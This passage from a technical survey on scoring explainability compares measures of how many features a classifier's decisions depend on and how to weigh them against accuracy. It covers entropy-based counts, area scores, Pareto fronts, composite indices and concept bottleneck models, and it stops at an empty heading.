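Suppose the effective number of features a spam filter relies on is two for legitimate emails and ten for spam, and that 95% of emails are legitimate. Weighting the classes by frequency gives a mean of 2.4, which is the expected number for the next email if the test data have a realistic mix. Weighting them equally gives 6. Equal weighting prevents a common class from hiding a rare one, which is useful when the rare class is the reason for having the classifier.

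Drichel and Meyer weighted every class equally when averaging the classification scores of their multiclass models, so that classes with many examples wouldn't dominate. This makes the average noisier, because two malware families had only five known domain names each, and those few names counted as much as thousands from another family. *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings* (2023) instead balanced the sample and averaged absolute attributions over 200 images. The importance of individual features still differed between outcome classes, so it helps to report a score for each class as well.

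*Feature Importance Estimation with Self-Attention Networks* (2020) calculates importance either over all inputs or only over correctly classified ones. According to the paper, using only correct predictions may give less noisy results, particularly when there are few inputs and the classifier is mediocre. Excluding wrong predictions is reasonable for finding features that are useful for the task. It is less suitable for judging trust, because users also see explanations of wrong decisions and don't know which ones are wrong.

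Leaving out errors can also distort comparisons between conditions. If noise lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%, the remaining correct predictions are probably for easier inputs, and they may be more concentrated for that reason alone. A fairer comparison uses the same inputs in both conditions and reports correct and incorrect predictions separately.

Some explanations can't be scored. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, show a case in which SHAP gave every feature of an Android app an attribution of zero. Each feature's share is then 0/0. Software often adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid an error, but this makes every share zero, and so the entropy is zero too. The exponential of zero is 1, so an empty explanation would count as a decision based on a single feature. Researchers should exclude such cases from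 the mean and report how many there were.

### Averaging over cut-offs

Instead of choosing one cut-off for counting important features, security researchers often average over all possible cut-offs. Warnecke and colleagues scale the attributions of a decision to lie between −1 and 1 and define the mass around zero as

MAZ(r) = ∫₋ᵣʳ h(x) dx,

where h is the normalized histogram of the scaled attributions. MAZ(r) is the fraction of features whose scaled attribution is no larger than r in either direction. The score is the area under this curve as r goes from 0 to 1, and a larger area means a sparser explanation.

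Decision A from the previous section had one share of 0.80 and four of 0.05. Dividing each share by the largest gives one value of 1 and four of 0.0625. The curve jumps to 80% at r = 0.0625 and stays there until r = 1, so the area is 0.8 × 0.9375 = 0.75. Decision B, with two shares of 0.50 and three of zero, has an area of 0.60.

The area is in fact a rescaled version of an earlier score. If one scales by the largest absolute attribution, then

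area = 1 − (sum of absolute attributions ÷ largest)/d,

where d is the number of features. Averaging over cut-offs therefore removes one arbitrary choice, but the result depends heavily on the largest attribution and on d.

*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents XSEC, a network that produces its own explanations, and reports the area for five security datasets. The results show how much d matters. The last column below applies the formula above to four of the datasets. Its values are approximate because software estimates the area from a histogram.

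| Dataset | Features, d | Area for XSEC | Implied sum ÷ largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF files | 135 | 0.909 | 12.3 |
| Malicious Windows programs | 100 | 0.849 | 15.1 |
| Network intrusion | 39 | 0.819 | 7.1 |
| Phishing websites | 38 | 0.793 | 7.9 |

The PDF explanations are the most concentrated by area and the phishing explanations the least, but a phishing explanation has fewer effective features than a PDF explanation (last column). Shreekumar and colleagues recognize this problem, which the Gini index also has. It makes a mean area over datasets with different d hard to interpret.

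The way software stores the data can also change d. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses an income dataset in which nine variables become 33 columns, because each category of a variable gets its own yes/no column. Suppose all nine variables matter equally to a decision, and each person's attributions fall on one column per variable. Scoring the variables gives an area of 0, and scoring the columns gives 1 − 9/33 = 0.73. Adding up each variable's attributions before scoring avoids this difference.

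The spacing of the cut-offs can also hide differences. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) uses steps of 0.1. With that spacing, decision A would look the same if its four small scaled values were 0.01 instead of 0.0625.

Warnecke and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four security systems, and Integrated Gradients had the largest area on all four. For one malicious Android app, LRP gave 14 features a scaled attribution above 0.2, while LEMNA gave 2,048. However, a large area doesn't mean the method found the right features. On the same malware detector, simple gradients had an area of 0.949, close to the 0.999 for Integrated Gradients, but removing their top features reduced the detector's score for its original answer much less than removing the top features from Integrated Gradients.

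A mean over datasets can also hide changes in ranking. In the results of Shreekumar and colleagues, Occlusion has the second-smallest area of ten methods on PDF files and the second-largest of nine on network attacks. LEMNA has no score on two datasets because it can't handle more than two classes, so its mean would cover different data from the other methods' means.

### A worked comparison of conditions

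*Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares concentration across conditions in detail. The researchers showed 2,164 people video clips from 105 scripted motorway events and collected 141,628 ratings of perceived risk. They used the ratings to estimate how perceived risk rose and fell during each event, then trained a neural network to predict it from features such as speed, distance and braking. The network isn't a classifier, because it predicts a level of risk, but the concentration scores work the same way.

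One study tested whether a network relied on fewer features when risk was higher. For each tenth of a second, the researchers calculated SHAP attributions, converted them to shares, and computed the largest share, the entropy and the effective number of features. They scored each moment before averaging, so the results describe individual predictions rather than the pooled importance of features.

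Next, they sorted the moments into 20 bins by risk. Within each bin, they first averaged the scores of moments from the same event, then averaged across events. Otherwise, an event that spent 20 seconds in a bin would count 20 times as much as one that spent one second there.

High and low risk levels occur in different numbers of events, so He and colleagues also matched the number of events across bins. They randomly drew as many events from each bin as the smallest bin contained, averaged their scores, and repeated this 800 times. They plotted the mean of the 800 results and the range containing the middle 95%.

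Matching the counts has two weaknesses. Events were drawn without replacement, so every draw from the bin with exactly M events contains the same events, and the interval has zero width. The bin with the least data therefore looks the most certain. Drawing with replacement, as in a standard bootstrap, would avoid this. Equal counts also don't ensure similar events. In one of the four event types, the top third of risk values starts at about 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.3 to 2.5 in the others. The highest bins may therefore contain a different mix of events from the lowest.

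He and colleagues largely avoided both problems with a second analysis, which measured the trend within each event. The median slope was 0.011, meaning the largest share rose by about one percentage point for each extra point of risk. The increase was statistically significant across the 105 events, but the researchers describe it as modest.

The overall trend is real in these data, but it is also less consistent across event types than their text suggests. They write that entropy mostly fell with risk in all four event types, which would mean rising concentration. But in their table, entropy rose in 16 of the 27 events in which the car reacted to hard braking, and the largest share increased in only 13 of them. Entropy did fall in nearly all events that combined merging with hard braking.

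### What to report beside the mean

A mean effective number of 2 could come from a classifier that uses two features in every decision, or from a classifier that uses one feature in 90% of decisions and eleven in the other 10%. Checking the decisions of these two classifiers involves very different work, so the mean should be reported with a measure of spread, such as the median and the 90th percentile.

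The score for the worst condition should be reported separately. Balagopalan and colleagues do this for fidelity, which is how well a simple explanatory model reproduces a classifier's output. They subtract each group's fidelity from the overall average and report the largest difference as the worst-group gap. For disadvantaged groups, fidelity was up to 21% below average. The same calculation works for concentration, where the worst group is the one whose decisions depend on the most features.

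Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, compared groups in this way, counting the features with an attribution above 0.01. They tested six explanation methods and two types of model on three datasets, comparing men with women or one racial group with another. They report significant differences in 11 of the 36 combinations, most often with Integrated Gradients. At the usual 5% level, we would expect about two by chance. However, each comparison rested on five random splits of the same dataset. These splits share many people, so the results are less independent than the test assumes.

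A gap between groups isn't necessarily a fault. Dai and colleagues point out that a model may really use more features for one group, and that forcing the explanations to be equally short could make them less faithful. Still, one group's explanations take more effort to check, and the overall mean would hide this.

Uncertainty intervals should come from resampling whole independent units. In the driving study, these units are events, because neighbouring moments in one event are nearly identical. In a hospital study, they would be patients rather than individual scans. Resampling the test cases doesn't capture differences between training runs, so a paper should also report the range of scores across several trained copies of the classifier.

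## How is concentration weighed against accuracy?

A classifier with more concentrated decisions can be less accurate. For example, model P might have an accuracy of 0.90 and a concentration score of 0.40, while model Q has an accuracy of 0.82 and a concentration score of 0.60. Researchers can report both numbers, combine them into one score, or list the models that no other model beats on both measures (the Pareto front).

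### What a weight means

The simplest composite score is a weighted average. If accuracy has weight w and concentration has weight 1 − w, then

P's score = 0.90w + 0.40(1 − w) = 0.40 + 0.50w

Q's score = 0.82w + 0.60(1 − w) = 0.60 + 0.22w.

With equal weights, Q scores higher, 0.71 to 0.65. If w is the weight on accuracy, the scores are equal when 0.28w = 0.20, so Q scores higher until w passes 0.71.

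Choosing the weight requires a value judgement as well as data. In 1,000 decisions, P makes 100 errors and Q makes 180, so choosing Q means accepting 80 more errors in return for decisions that depend on fewer features. If the errors are wrongly refused loans, they harm the applicants, while the bank's staff benefit by having less to check. An experiment could measure how much time the staff save and how many wrong refusals they catch, but not how many hours of staff time are worth one wrongly refused loan.

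The effect of the weight also depends on the scales of the two measures. Suppose the concentration score is the Gini index, and a developer doubles the number of features by adding ones that neither model uses. The indices rise to 0.70 for P and 0.80 for Q, which halves the gap. Q now wins only when w is below 0.56. At a weight of 0.60, the winner changes from Q to P, although both models make the same decisions as before.

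The weight on accuracy, w, acts as an exchange rate. It makes one point of accuracy worth w/(1 − w) points of concentration, which is 2.5 points at the tipping point of 0.71. Equal weights also set a rate, one for one, which few people would deliberately choose for a medical test.

### Reporting both numbers

*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) keeps the measures separate. Its metrics are "explainer-agnostic", meaning they work with the output of any attribution method. Two of them measure concentration, using global importances rescaled to add up to 1.

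The α-feature importance is the number of features needed to cover a chosen share α of the total (a score from the second section), divided by the number of features available. Lower values mean more concentration.

Spread divergence measures how far the importances are from a perfectly even distribution. If p is the list of importances, u is the even distribution and m is the average of the two, then

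S = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(u‖m),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. S is 0 when all features matter equally, and higher values mean more concentration.

The two metrics can rank decisions in opposite orders. Lower α-feature importance means more concentration, and its values for decisions A and B from the second section are 0.2 and 0.4, so A is more concentrated by that metric. B is more concentrated by spread divergence, which is higher for more concentrated decisions and equals 0.28 for A and 0.40 for B (with logarithms to base 2).

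Munoz and colleagues applied the metrics to four models trained on Adult, a dataset of census records used to predict whether a person has a high income. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, while a random forest averages trees built separately. The fluctuation ratio in the last column is how often the average prediction changes direction as a feature's value increases.

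| Model | Accuracy | Fraction of features covering 80% | Spread divergence | Fluctuation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.874 | 0.083 | 0.755 | 0.206 |
| Logistic regression | 0.850 | 0.125 | 0.697 | 0.000 |
| Random forest | 0.849 | 0.125 | 0.728 | 0.170 |
| Neural network | 0.844 | 0.208 | 0.630 | 0.029 |

XGBoost is the most accurate of the four models and the most concentrated on both metrics, so it ranks first however accuracy and concentration are weighted. But it also has the highest fluctuation ratio, which makes the effect of each feature harder to describe, and its most important features differ most between the two predicted classes. Concentration scores alone would make XGBoost seem the easiest model to explain.

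The ranking was different on US-Crime, a regression task (predicting a number instead of a category). The random forest was the most concentrated model, with 8.9% of the features covering 80% of the importance, but XGBoost had a slightly smaller error (0.138 against 0.141). The neural network had the largest error and needed 48.5% of the features to cover the same share of importance. On these two measures, someone could reasonably choose either the random forest or XGBoost, but not the network.

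Separately reported metrics become harder to read as their number grows. Munoz and colleagues plot their metrics as a polygon for each model and treat a regular polygon as a sign of balance, but a model that did equally badly on every metric would also have a regular polygon.

### Composite scores

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposes subtracting a penalty for size from a model's performance:

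adjusted performance = performance − λ × max(size − c, 0).

An explanation's size can be the number of rules in it or the number of features it uses. Each rule or feature beyond the first c adds λ to the penalty. With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, for example, an explanation with five rules has a penalty of 0.02. For features, Rosenfeld suggests that c might be around seven, but wants further studies for each purpose.

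Take a model with 30 features and an accuracy of 0.90, and another with 10 features and an accuracy of 0.82. With c = 7 and λ = 0.005, their adjusted accuracies are 0.785 and 0.805, so the smaller model scores higher. It would score lower if λ were below 0.004. An advantage of this formula is that λ is easy to interpret, since at 0.005 each extra feature must add at least half a percentage point of accuracy. Its weakness is that it measures size with a hard count, but one could use an effective number of features instead.

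Rosenfeld also suggests reporting the difference in performance between an opaque model and the best transparent one. In an invented example, a hospital can detect cancer with 99.5% accuracy using an opaque model or 95.5% using a transparent one. The hospital should use the opaque model only if the smallest gain for which it would give up transparency is less than four percentage points. If the difference is zero, Rosenfeld always recommends the transparent model.

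Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, use a weighted sum for algorithms that produce if–then rules:

score = α₁ × predictivity + α₂ × stability + α₃ × simplicity,

where the three weights add up to 1 and the analyst chooses them. Each part lies between 0 and 1:

- Predictivity is 1 minus the model's error rate divided by the error rate of a simple baseline, such as always predicting the most common class.
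- Stability is the overlap between the rules learned from two independent samples, calculated as twice the number of shared rules divided by the total number of rules in both sets.
- Simplicity compares the total number of conditions in all the rules. The algorithm with the fewest conditions scores 1, and one with twice as many scores 0.5.

Using predictivity instead of accuracy considerably changes the trade-off with concentration. If 80% of cases belong to the most common class, the baseline's error rate is 0.20. P's predictivity is then 1 − 0.10/0.20 = 0.50, while Q's is only 0.10. In a weighted average with concentration, P would overtake Q when predictivity has a weight of 0.33, compared with 0.71 for accuracy.

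The effect of simplicity depends on which other algorithms are in the comparison. The table shows three hypothetical algorithms with equal weights.

| Algorithm | Predictivity | Stability | Conditions | Score without Z | Score with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2 | – | 0.42 |

Y ranks above X until Z is added, and then X ranks above Y, even though Z is nearly useless and comes last. Z is so short that the simplicity scores of X and Y both drop close to zero, which puts X ahead because it has better predictivity. Margot and Luta state that their score only makes sense within the set of algorithms compared, and suggest that a survey of how many rules people are willing to read could provide a fixed standard.

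Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026), in *SR4-Fit*, extend this score to four parts with equal weights. They call the result the Enhanced (or Extended) Interpretability Score, E-IPS:

E-IPS = 0.25 × F + 0.25 × S + 0.25 × (1 − N) + 0.25 × (1 − C).

For classifiers, F is the F1 score, which combines the fraction of flagged cases that are correct with the fraction of true cases found. S is the stability measure from Margot and Luta, N is the number of rules, and C is the average number of conditions per rule. N and C are rescaled so that the lowest value in the comparison becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

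With four equal weights, performance counts for a quarter of the score and interpretability for three quarters. A model can therefore offset a loss of 0.03 in F1 by gaining 0.01 on the average of the three interpretability parts. Simplicity also gets twice the weight of stability because it is split into two parts.

Because of the rescaling, a model's score depends on its competitors, as in the X, Y and Z example. The random forest in the comparison had 8,000 to 9,000 rules in the regression tasks. Compared with a forest of 9,000 rules, a model with 20 rules would score 1.00 for its number of rules and a model with 200 would score 0.98, although the second takes far more work to read. Murali Krishnan and Hougen found that their own algorithm, SR4-Fit, and the older RuleFit had better average scores for rules and stability in regression than in classification. They attribute this to the random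 forest doing worse in regression.

The results for E-IPS are also noisy. The researchers predicted the winners of US House elections from four versions of a demographic dataset. When the data included the parties' vote percentages, SR4-Fit had the highest E-IPS on three of the four versions, but its lead over RuleFit was only 0.011 to 0.019. The standard deviation across the 30 trials was about 0.16 to 0.24, so a lead this small is a poor basis for choosing between the two algorithms. Without the vote percentages, SR4-Fit came first on only one version.

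Other composites include the Clarity score, for classifiers built on named concepts, and a trust score that penalizes dispersed attributions.

### A composite for explanation methods

Christian Oliva and Luis Lago-Fernández introduced the Explainability-Performance Coefficient (EPC) in 2025 to compare explanation methods applied to the same classifier, not to compare classifiers. Their 2026 paper, *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, turned it into a single score.

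One ranks the features by attribution and splits them into the k% with the lowest attributions and the rest. One then measures the classifier's performance twice, with only the higher-ranked features left in place and with only the lower-ranked ones. The coefficient is

EPC(k) = (k/100) × (P_high − P_low)/P_all,

where P_all is the performance with all features. Suppose a classifier with an accuracy of 0.90 still reaches 0.88 using only the top 20% of features, but reaches 0.55 using only the other 80%. Then EPC(80) = 0.8 × (0.88 − 0.55)/0.90 = 0.29. The ideal value is 0.80, which would require the top features to preserve all of the performance and the others to preserve none. The factor k/100 gives more credit to a method that achieves the separation with fewer top features.

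The EPC score measures how close the coefficient is to the ideal line over all values of k:

E = 1 − Δk × Σ (k/100 − EPC(k))/50,

where Δk is the step between values of k, and 50 is the area under the ideal line. A score of 1 means that the method matches the ideal throughout.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández warn that EPC scores are only comparable between explanation methods on the same model. On handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients scored 0.94 for a network with 97% accuracy and 1.77 for one with 53% accuracy, so choosing a classifier by its EPC score would have selected the much less accurate one. The weaker network scored above the supposed maximum because removing irrelevant features improved its performance.

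Oliva and Lago-Fernández's "human-centered" validation compared explanations with existing human annotations and had no participants. For film reviews, they checked how often each word had one of the five highest or five lowest attributions in a review, and correlated the result with AFINN, a hand-made list that rates words from −5 (negative) to +5 (positive). Integrated Gradients had the highest EPC score (0.92) and the highest correlation (0.65). Three other methods had EPC scores of 0.79 or 0.80 and correlations of 0.58 to 0.61. EPC and the correlation rank the methods in the same order, but two of these methods are mathematically identical in this test, so the comparison includes only three distinct methods.

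For photographs, the researchers measured the fraction of the top 1% of pixel values that fell inside a hand-drawn box around the main object. It was 0.78 for Integrated Gradients and 0.65 for Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions. When they removed pixels by blurring them, the EPC score was 0.80 for Integrated Gradients and 0.20 for Grad-CAM. When they set the pixels to zero instead, the order reversed, with 0.06 for Integrated Gradients and 0.21 for Grad-CAM. They argue that zeros create artificial edges that confuse the classifier, which is plausible, but the validation succeeds only with blurring.

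Agreement with the boxes also tests domain knowledge rather than faithfulness. In one photograph of a parachutist, Grad-CAM highlighted only blue sky outside the box. Given only those pixels, the classifier was still 96% confident of the right answer. The explanation scored zero against the human annotation even though it included something the classifier relied on.

### Pareto fronts

A model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the models that no other model dominates. P and Q are both on the front, because P is more accurate and Q is more concentrated. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 and a concentration score of 0.55 is not on the front, because Q beats it on both measures.

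The front requires no weights, and it can include good options that a weighted average would never select. For example, model M has an accuracy of 0.85 and a concentration score of 0.47, and neither P nor Q dominates it. M has a higher weighted average than P only if the weight is below 0.58, and a higher one than Q only if the weight is above 0.81, so no weight ranks M first. But if a bank requires an accuracy of at least 0.84 and a concentration score of at least 0.45, M is the only one of the three it can use.

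Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, searched for a front with four measures: prediction error, number of features used, interaction strength and main effect complexity. They counted a feature as used if replacing its values with random values from other cases changed any prediction. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the number of features as a popular and easily measured stand-in for interpretability. Interaction strength is the fraction of the variation in the predictions that a sum of separate effects, one per feature, can't reproduce. Main effect complexity is roughly the number of straight-line pieces needed to draw the effect of a typical feature.

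The task was to predict the quality of 4,870 white wines, on a scale of 0 to 10, from 11 chemical properties. An automated search tried 500 combinations of model type and settings, and 27 models were on the front. Their average errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.63 quality points. Molnar and colleagues present four of them in detail.

| Model | Average error | Features used | Interaction strength | Main effect complexity |
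|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, up to 8 levels | 0.41 | 11 | 0.64 | 4.2 |
| Boosted trees, up to 3 levels | 0.52 | 11 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Single decision tree | 0.59 | 4 | 0.20 | 2 |

The decision tree was the most accurate of the models on the front that used seven features or fewer, but its error was over 40% higher than that of the best model. Much of this loss may come from simpler relationships between features rather than from using fewer of them, because the support vector machine, which had no interactions, did almost as badly with all 11 features. The search also had no setting for leaving out particular features. A model could only drop them as a side effect of other settings, such as a limit on tree depth, so the search could easily have missed accurate models with few features.

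Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023) removed this limitation in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*. Their search chooses which features an XGBoost model may use, which of them may interact, and which must have an effect in only one direction. Like evolution, it combines and alters the better models in each round. They tested it on 20 two-category tasks and repeated every search ten times.

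To compare whole fronts, they used the dominated hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible results a front covers. With two measures, this is an area. For P and Q, the area measured from zero is 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.82 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.524. The new search covered more than the combined results of four standard methods. The table shows how often it found a model that dominated each standard method's model.

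| Standard method | Runs in which the search found a dominating model |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 81% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 46% |
| XGBoost tuned for performance | 40% |
| Elastic net (a linear model that can drop features) | 30% |

In 40% of runs, someone using ordinary XGBoost could have had a model that was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. According to Schneider and colleagues, the best models from their search perform about as well as tuned XGBoost while using fewer features. The comparison favours their search in one respect, because they counted every feature in an ordinary XGBoost model as lacking a consistent direction, even if its effect had one, since nothing in the model guaranteed it. They also left the random forest untuned, which may partly explain the 81%.

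Murali Krishnan and Hougen also use a Pareto front to avoid depending on the weights in E-IPS. They compare F1 with a Rule Understandability Score, the average of the three E-IPS parts that don't measure performance. The results below are averages for the election classifiers.

| Model | F1 | Rule Understandability Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.944 | 0.489 |
| SR4-Fit | 0.915 | 0.699 |
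| Decision tree | 0.911 | 0.251 |
| RuleFit | 0.887 | 0.629 |

SR4-Fit dominates RuleFit and the decision tree, so the choice is between SR4-Fit and the random forest. In a weighted average, the random forest would win only if F1 had more than 88% of the weight. The table is more useful than that average because it shows that the random forest's F1 is 0.03 higher, while SR4-Fit has a much shorter set of rules. A Pareto front avoids the need to choose weights, but it doesn't solve the scaling problem, because the understandability scores still depend on which models are compared.

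### Does concentration cost accuracy?

The computer scientists Cynthia Rudin and Lesia Semenova argue that models that are both simple and accurate often exist. They base this on the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that perform almost as well as the best one. If this set is large, it probably includes some simple models. Noisy data tend to make it large, and data about people, such as medical or criminal records, are often noisy.

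Noise can have this effect because it shrinks the differences in measured accuracy between models. If a fraction p of the labels are wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of p + (1 − 2p)a. With a quarter of the labels wrong, P's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.70 and Q's from 0.82 to 0.66. The gap between them halves, so more models fall within any fixed distance of the best. The argument suggests that simple models are likely, but it doesn't guarantee one for a particular dataset or provide a quick way to find it.

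Schneider and colleagues' results support the argument, at least for tabular data with two categories. A study by Kruschel and colleagues of generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, also supports it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as strong evidence against the assumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

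However, the random forest predicted better than SR4-Fit in all four comparisons by Murali Krishnan and Hougen. The difference in F1 was 0.029 for the elections and 0.015 for standard classification datasets. In regression, the difference in R², the fraction of the variation a model explains, was 0.085 for vote percentages and only 0.007 for standard datasets.

The loss of accuracy varies just as much in another experiment by Molnar and colleagues. When predicting the properties of superconductors, a random forest with 81 features had a mean squared error of 167, while a decision tree with 8 features had an error of 325, nearly twice as high. When predicting the age of abalone, a type of shellfish, the best models had an error of 4.6 with all 8 features, while an additive model with 4 features had an error of 5.3, which is 15% higher. The models also differ in type, so the increases in error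 can't be attributed to the number of features alone.

Most of this evidence is about simplicity rather than concentration. XGBoost combines many trees and is not at all simple, but on the Adult data it had the most concentrated importances and the highest accuracy of the four models. A model can also keep many minor features for accuracy and still base most of each decision on two or three. Such a model would have a high soft score but not a low hard count, so concentration may well reduce accuracy less than removing features does. None of these studies tests this directly by training the same type of model to different levels of concentration.

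The 2026 benchmark by Billa and colleagues is much larger, covering 16 interpretable methods (nine for regression and seven for classification) and 216 real datasets. In regression, Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, usually performed best. In classification, no method was consistently ahead, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which would do best. Someone building a classifier should therefore try several interpretable methods before concluding that interpretability reduces accuracy. Methods that explicitly search for small models took significantly longer to train, which the researchers call an "interpretability tax". The benchmark compares interpretable methods only with one another, so it doesn't measure how much less accurate they are than opaque models.

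Billa and colleagues chose not to rank the methods by interpretability, because they consider it impossible to compare different types of model consistently and objectively. One can count the non-zero weights in a linear model and the branches in a decision tree, but there is no agreed number of branches that is as hard to understand as ten weights. K-nearest neighbours, another of their methods, has no weights or branches to count. It classifies a case from the most similar known cases, so a person would check its decision by examining those.

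Concentration scores may only partly solve this problem. One can calculate attributions for all of these models and compare the effective numbers of features, but two models with an effective number of three can still differ greatly in how hard they are to understand. In a linear model, each of the three features changes the result by a fixed amount per unit, while in a boosted model the effect of each feature can rise, fall and depend on the other two.

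## How are classifiers built on named concepts scored?

Concept bottleneck models avoid some of the disagreement between attribution methods. Such a model scores an input on a list of named concepts, such as "yellow body" or "black wings" for a photograph of a bird, and then predicts the class from those scores alone. The second step is a weighted sum, so one can count the concepts each class uses. Researchers therefore often report a model's accuracy at a fixed number of concepts.

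### How a concept bottleneck model decides

A neural network, called the backbone, turns the image into a list of numbers. A concept layer combines these numbers into one score per concept. Developers usually standardize the scores, so that zero is the average over the training images and a negative score means less evidence for the concept than average. The final layer is a linear model like the one in the loan example, but with a separate set of weights for each class. It predicts the class with the highest total.

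*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) defines a concept's contribution to a class as its score times its weight. The table shows the calculation for an invented photograph and the class "goldfinch".

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow body | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 60% |
| Black wings | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 24% |
| Long tail | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Pointed beak | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4% |
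| Red head | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 2% |

The absence of a concept can support a class. The long tail contributes +0.5 because the photograph shows little sign of one and goldfinches don't have one. An explanation would list this as "NOT long tail". In LF-CBM, an older system, 23% of the top-five reasons for bird decisions took this form.

Only the last step of these classifiers is transparent. Its weights show how much each named concept counts toward a class, and nobody has to choose an attribution method or a baseline. The contributions add up exactly to the class total, apart from a constant. But the concept scores still come from a neural network, so if the score named "yellow body" really responds to green leaves, the explanation will be misleading even though its arithmetic is correct.

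### The Number of Effective Concepts

Srivastava and colleagues measure concentration with the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) × Σ (number of concepts with a non-zero weight for class j),

where the sum runs over all C classes. If three classes use three, five and seven concepts, the NEC is 5. Despite its name, it is a hard count, not an effective number of the kind calculated from entropy or squared shares. A hard count works better here than for attributions, because the training method sets many weights to exactly zero.

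ANEC-5 is the accuracy at an NEC of 5, which Srivastava and colleagues chose so that a person could easily inspect every concept behind a decision. ANEC-avg is the mean accuracy at NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. To reach a target NEC, they train a series of final layers with progressively weaker penalties on the weights, take the one with the closest NEC, and delete its smallest weights until the NEC matches the target.

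If a model is trained with many concepts, showing users only the top five gives a poor account of how it makes predictions. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, by deleting all but the five largest weights for each class. The predictions changed in 49% of cases for LF-CBM, 81% for LaBo and 98% for LM4CV, three earlier systems with no limit on NEC. They changed in only 0.12% of cases for VLG-CBM, the researchers' own system, which they had already trained to an NEC of 5.

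Later papers also compare models at matched NECs, but not always at NECs low enough for a person to check the concepts. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses average NECs of about 27 to 33. With one backbone, its model scored 66.3% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and LF-CBM scored 66.0%. Its model also used about 1.5 more concepts per class on average across the datasets, so this small lead is weak evidence of which model is better.

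### Random concepts and information leakage

NEC is also meant to limit information leakage, which occurs when concept scores carry information about the class that is unrelated to the concepts' names.

For example, suppose the backbone produces two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and two meaningless concepts equal z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. A classifier that uses 3z₁ + z₂ can compute it by adding twice the first concept to the second, so it loses nothing by using the concepts, whatever their names are.

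Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version. Let the backbone produce d numbers, let the concept layer consist of k random mixtures of them, and let w be the weights of any linear classifier that uses the backbone directly. The expected squared error in reproducing that classifier from the random concepts is at most

λ × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d,

where λ is the largest variance of the backbone's output in any direction. The limit on the error falls steadily as k grows, and with d random concepts the copy is perfect. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean anything.

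They then left the concept layer at its random starting values, trained only the final layer, and varied the NEC. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, random concepts came close to the best accuracy when the NEC was large, but their accuracy fell quickly as the NEC dropped. VLG-CBM's accuracy barely changed. The table gives results in percent. CLIP is a widely used network trained to match images with text.

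| Dataset and backbone | Random, ANEC-5 | Random, ANEC-avg | VLG-CBM, ANEC-5 | VLG-CBM, ANEC-avg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6 | 77.5 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5 | 47.2 | 65.7 | 66.5 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0 | 39.6 | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4 | 40.1 | 60.4 | 66.0 |
| CUB, network trained on CUB | 68.9 | 73.4 | 75.8 | 75.8 |

In the first four rows, random concepts do much worse at an NEC of 5, which supports the claim that a low NEC limits leakage. The last row, where the backbone had already learned to tell the same 200 species apart, gives less support. Random concepts reached 68.9% with five per class, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network. LF-CBM, whose concepts have sensible names, reached only 53.5%. Ranking these models by ANEC-5 would therefore put random concepts well above named ones.

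The theorem helps explain this result. It concerns the number of concepts available, while NEC limits the number each class uses. The random layer had 512 concepts, as many as the backbone has outputs, and training could pick a different five for each species. An ANEC-5 result is therefore hard to interpret without the result for random concepts on the same backbone.

### Counting concepts by contribution

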